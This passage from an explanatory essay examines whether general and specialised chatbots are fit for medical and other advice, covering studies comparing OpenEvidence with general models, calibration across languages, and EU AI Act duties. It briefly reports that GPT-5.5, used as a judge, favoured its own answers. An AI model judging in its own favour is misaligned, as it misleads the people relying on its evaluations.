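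These medical models are also built on the same base models as general products. MedGemma comes from Google's Gemma, and Baichuan M3 from Alibaba's Qwen. A specialised model may therefore inherit its base model's gaps in other languages. A hospital that buys one may also not get a second opinion independent of general products with the same base.

The sharpest dispute is over finished products for doctors. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions using medical literature, and its maker says about 40 per cent of American physicians use it. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared it and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions, with other AI models grading the answers. According to *Generalist Versus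 Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), peer reviewers objected that general models may have been trained on the answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on ones doctors had asked. Twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing which product wrote them, and the general models again did better.

Feng and colleagues got the opposite result. They showed doctors pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and calculated

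win difference = share of comparisons won − share lost.

For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. The general models could all search the web, so access to search was not enough to match the specialised tool. However, the doctors rated OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 as equally accurate in 40 per cent of comparisons. They rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45 per cent and less accurate in about 15 per cent. The doctors also seem to have favoured longer answers. Every model had a positive accuracy score when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer 83 per cent of the time.

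Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence accuses its critics of asking for access to its system to build a competing product, and Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, says they disclosed their relevant interests. In the study by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, although none of the researchers worked for the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 149 finished the evaluation. OpenEvidence still led among doctors who did not have an account with it, but by a smaller margin.

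Feng and colleagues suggest a less suspicious explanation, which is that doctors may send different questions to different tools. Their questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, while the real questions in the other study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. In each study, the better answers came from the kind of product that doctors had chosen for their questions. Adam Rodman, a doctor whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. A neutral team could test this explanation by collecting questions from both products and having the same doctors judge both sets.

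If the explanation is right, "Which is better for medicine?" is too broad a question, because these tools have many uses in medicine. The result is also evidence that developers can correct a general model's weaknesses, since Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for one group of users. Neither study measured whether patients got better care.

### Whether users can see the weak areas

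Someone who asks a chatbot a question may not know enough to notice what is missing from the answer. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) gives the example of a person in the United States who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. The right number depends on the person's hospital and insurance plan. A librarian might know to ask about these, and a list of search results would at least show that different organisations run different lines, but a chatbot might give only one number. Bender and a friend waited on hold for a long time to speak to a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong plan, according to the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022).

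In another example, a tenant asks who can help them avoid eviction. The web pages that match the question come from local governments, charities and predatory companies. An answer that blends these pages hides the range of sources and makes it harder for the tenant to judge which to trust.

Shah and Bender's criticism of how chatbots affect learning has held up much better than their technical criticism. They said that language models do no reasoning and that replacing a human information specialist would take "science-fiction level advances in technology". Models now solve hard mathematical problems, chatbots link to the pages they use, and Microsoft's MAI-DxO questions a simulated patient before it gives a diagnosis. But the criticism about learning would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake. Emily Bender argues in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024) that people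 learn what to trust by refining their questions and comparing sources, and that a ready-made answer takes this work away.

How much that matters depends on what the person wants. Shah and Bender list 20 intentions that people have when they search, and they classify only five as looking up something the person can already specify. The list doesn't show how often people do each kind of search, though. Many people also use ChatGPT to edit text they have already written, which involves little searching. Shah and Bender's *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) makes the more modest complaint that the field is rushing ahead without enough study of the uses these systems are meant to serve.

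Bender also argues that a system that is right 95 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more. Suppose users check 10 per cent of the better system's answers and 95 per cent of the worse one's, and catch every mistake in the answers they check. Unnoticed errors then make up 4.5 per cent of the better system's answers and 2.5 per cent of the worse one's. If users checked 60 per cent of the better system's answers, its rate of unnoticed errors would fall to 2 per cent, below the worse system's. The argument therefore depends on how much people check, and it is weaker if the chatbot can flag the answers that need checking.

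### Whether models know what they do not know

A chatbot could warn people about its weak areas or decline to answer. To do this well it needs to be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. But a chatbot can be calibrated overall and still fail to warn some users. Suppose it expresses 80 per cent confidence in every answer. It is right 90 per cent of the time in English, which makes up three-quarters of its questions, and 50 per cent of the time in other languages. Its average accuracy is 80 per cent, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but speakers of other languages get no warning that its answers to them are less reliable. A useful test therefore has to report calibration separately for each subject and group of users.

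Medical benchmarks suggest that models are not yet good at this. MetaMedQA, one that Warner and colleagues used, tests whether models recognise the limits of their medical knowledge. Its makers reported in 2025 that the tested models often answered confidently even when none of the options was correct. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better.

Models produce some signs of uncertainty that users seldom see. Warner and colleagues found that reasoning models typically wrote more when they got a question wrong. The extra reasoning probably did not cause the mistakes, because OpenAI's open models generally scored higher when set to reason for longer. Harder questions seem to prompt both more reasoning and more errors. Rearranging the options in a multiple-choice question can also reveal an uncertain answer. On one small test, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points when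 the researchers shuffled the options, but by only 2 when they repeated the test with the options in the same order. Developers could use these signs to decide when a chatbot should express doubt, though a long answer to a hard question may also be right.

Asking another model to check the answer is less reliable than it sounds. Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which product was best, but they reported larger differences between products and often ranked the others in a different order. Gemini's rankings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the doctors' and Claude's had 0.27, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse. GPT-5.5, which tended to favour its own answers, had −0.20. Combining the three models' judgements gave −0.07, which was worse than Gemini or Claude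 alone.

The claim that users cannot tell which answers are weak is therefore broadly right about current products, but it may not stay true. As Kalai and colleagues argued, developers could reward models for admitting uncertainty. But better warnings would not improve a chatbot's knowledge in its weak areas. In the example above, a chatbot that learned to decline whenever it was less than 70 per cent sure would keep answering in English but might refuse many questions in other languages, which would be more honest but still leave those users without an answer.

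### Should every subject meet a minimum?

The last premise is a judgement about what developers owe to users, so no experiment can settle it. The main alternative is a comparative standard, under which a chatbot is good enough if it does better than whatever the person would otherwise use. Many people cannot afford a doctor or lawyer. A tenant's only other source might be a neighbour who is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the chatbot is wrong 20 per cent of the time, withdrawing it for exceeding a 10 per cent error limit would leave the tenant worse off.

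The comparison has to be with a realistic alternative, though, which is often a search engine. In the British trial of medical advice, people who used their normal methods did better at naming relevant conditions than those who used a chatbot. When little text exists in a person's language, both the chatbot and the alternatives can be poor. Judging the chatbot only against those alternatives would then mean accepting the worst service for the people with the fewest choices.

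The premise is easier to defend if the minimum varies with the harm a mistake could do, as t(u) does in the definition of fitness. A dull poem in Fijian is no reason to withhold a chatbot from Fijian speakers. Wrong advice about a child's medicine is more serious, and a chatbot that can't meet the minimum for such advice could say so and direct the parent to a pharmacist or clinic. A general-purpose chatbot could then accept questions on every subject and decline to answer those for which it falls below the minimum.

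### Terms of use and the EU AI Act

OpenAI puts much of the responsibility on the user. In its terms, it tells people not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Its usage policies of October 2025 also prohibit using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A company that builds a legal assistant on OpenAI's model therefore has to involve a lawyer. The terms don't stop ChatGPT from discussing a user's symptoms or tenancy.

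The European Union's AI Act gives the model's maker some duties that the maker cannot pass on to users. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation must cover the tasks the model is meant to perform and the type and origin of its training data. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

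The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* explains that the Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request changes. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, delayed other parts of the Act but did not change these dates.

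This documentation could help a builder avoid a base model's weak areas, but only if it describes them in enough detail. The Act does not require error rates for each subject or language, and a provider might describe the intended tasks as broadly as "answering questions". The documents go to builders and regulators, not to the people who use the chatbot.

Stricter rules apply to systems with high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants. These rules come closer to a test of fitness because they are based on the intended purpose stated in the provider's instructions and promotional material. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a hiring tool takes on the duties of a high-risk provider and needs the model maker's documentation to fulfil them. The Omnibus postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
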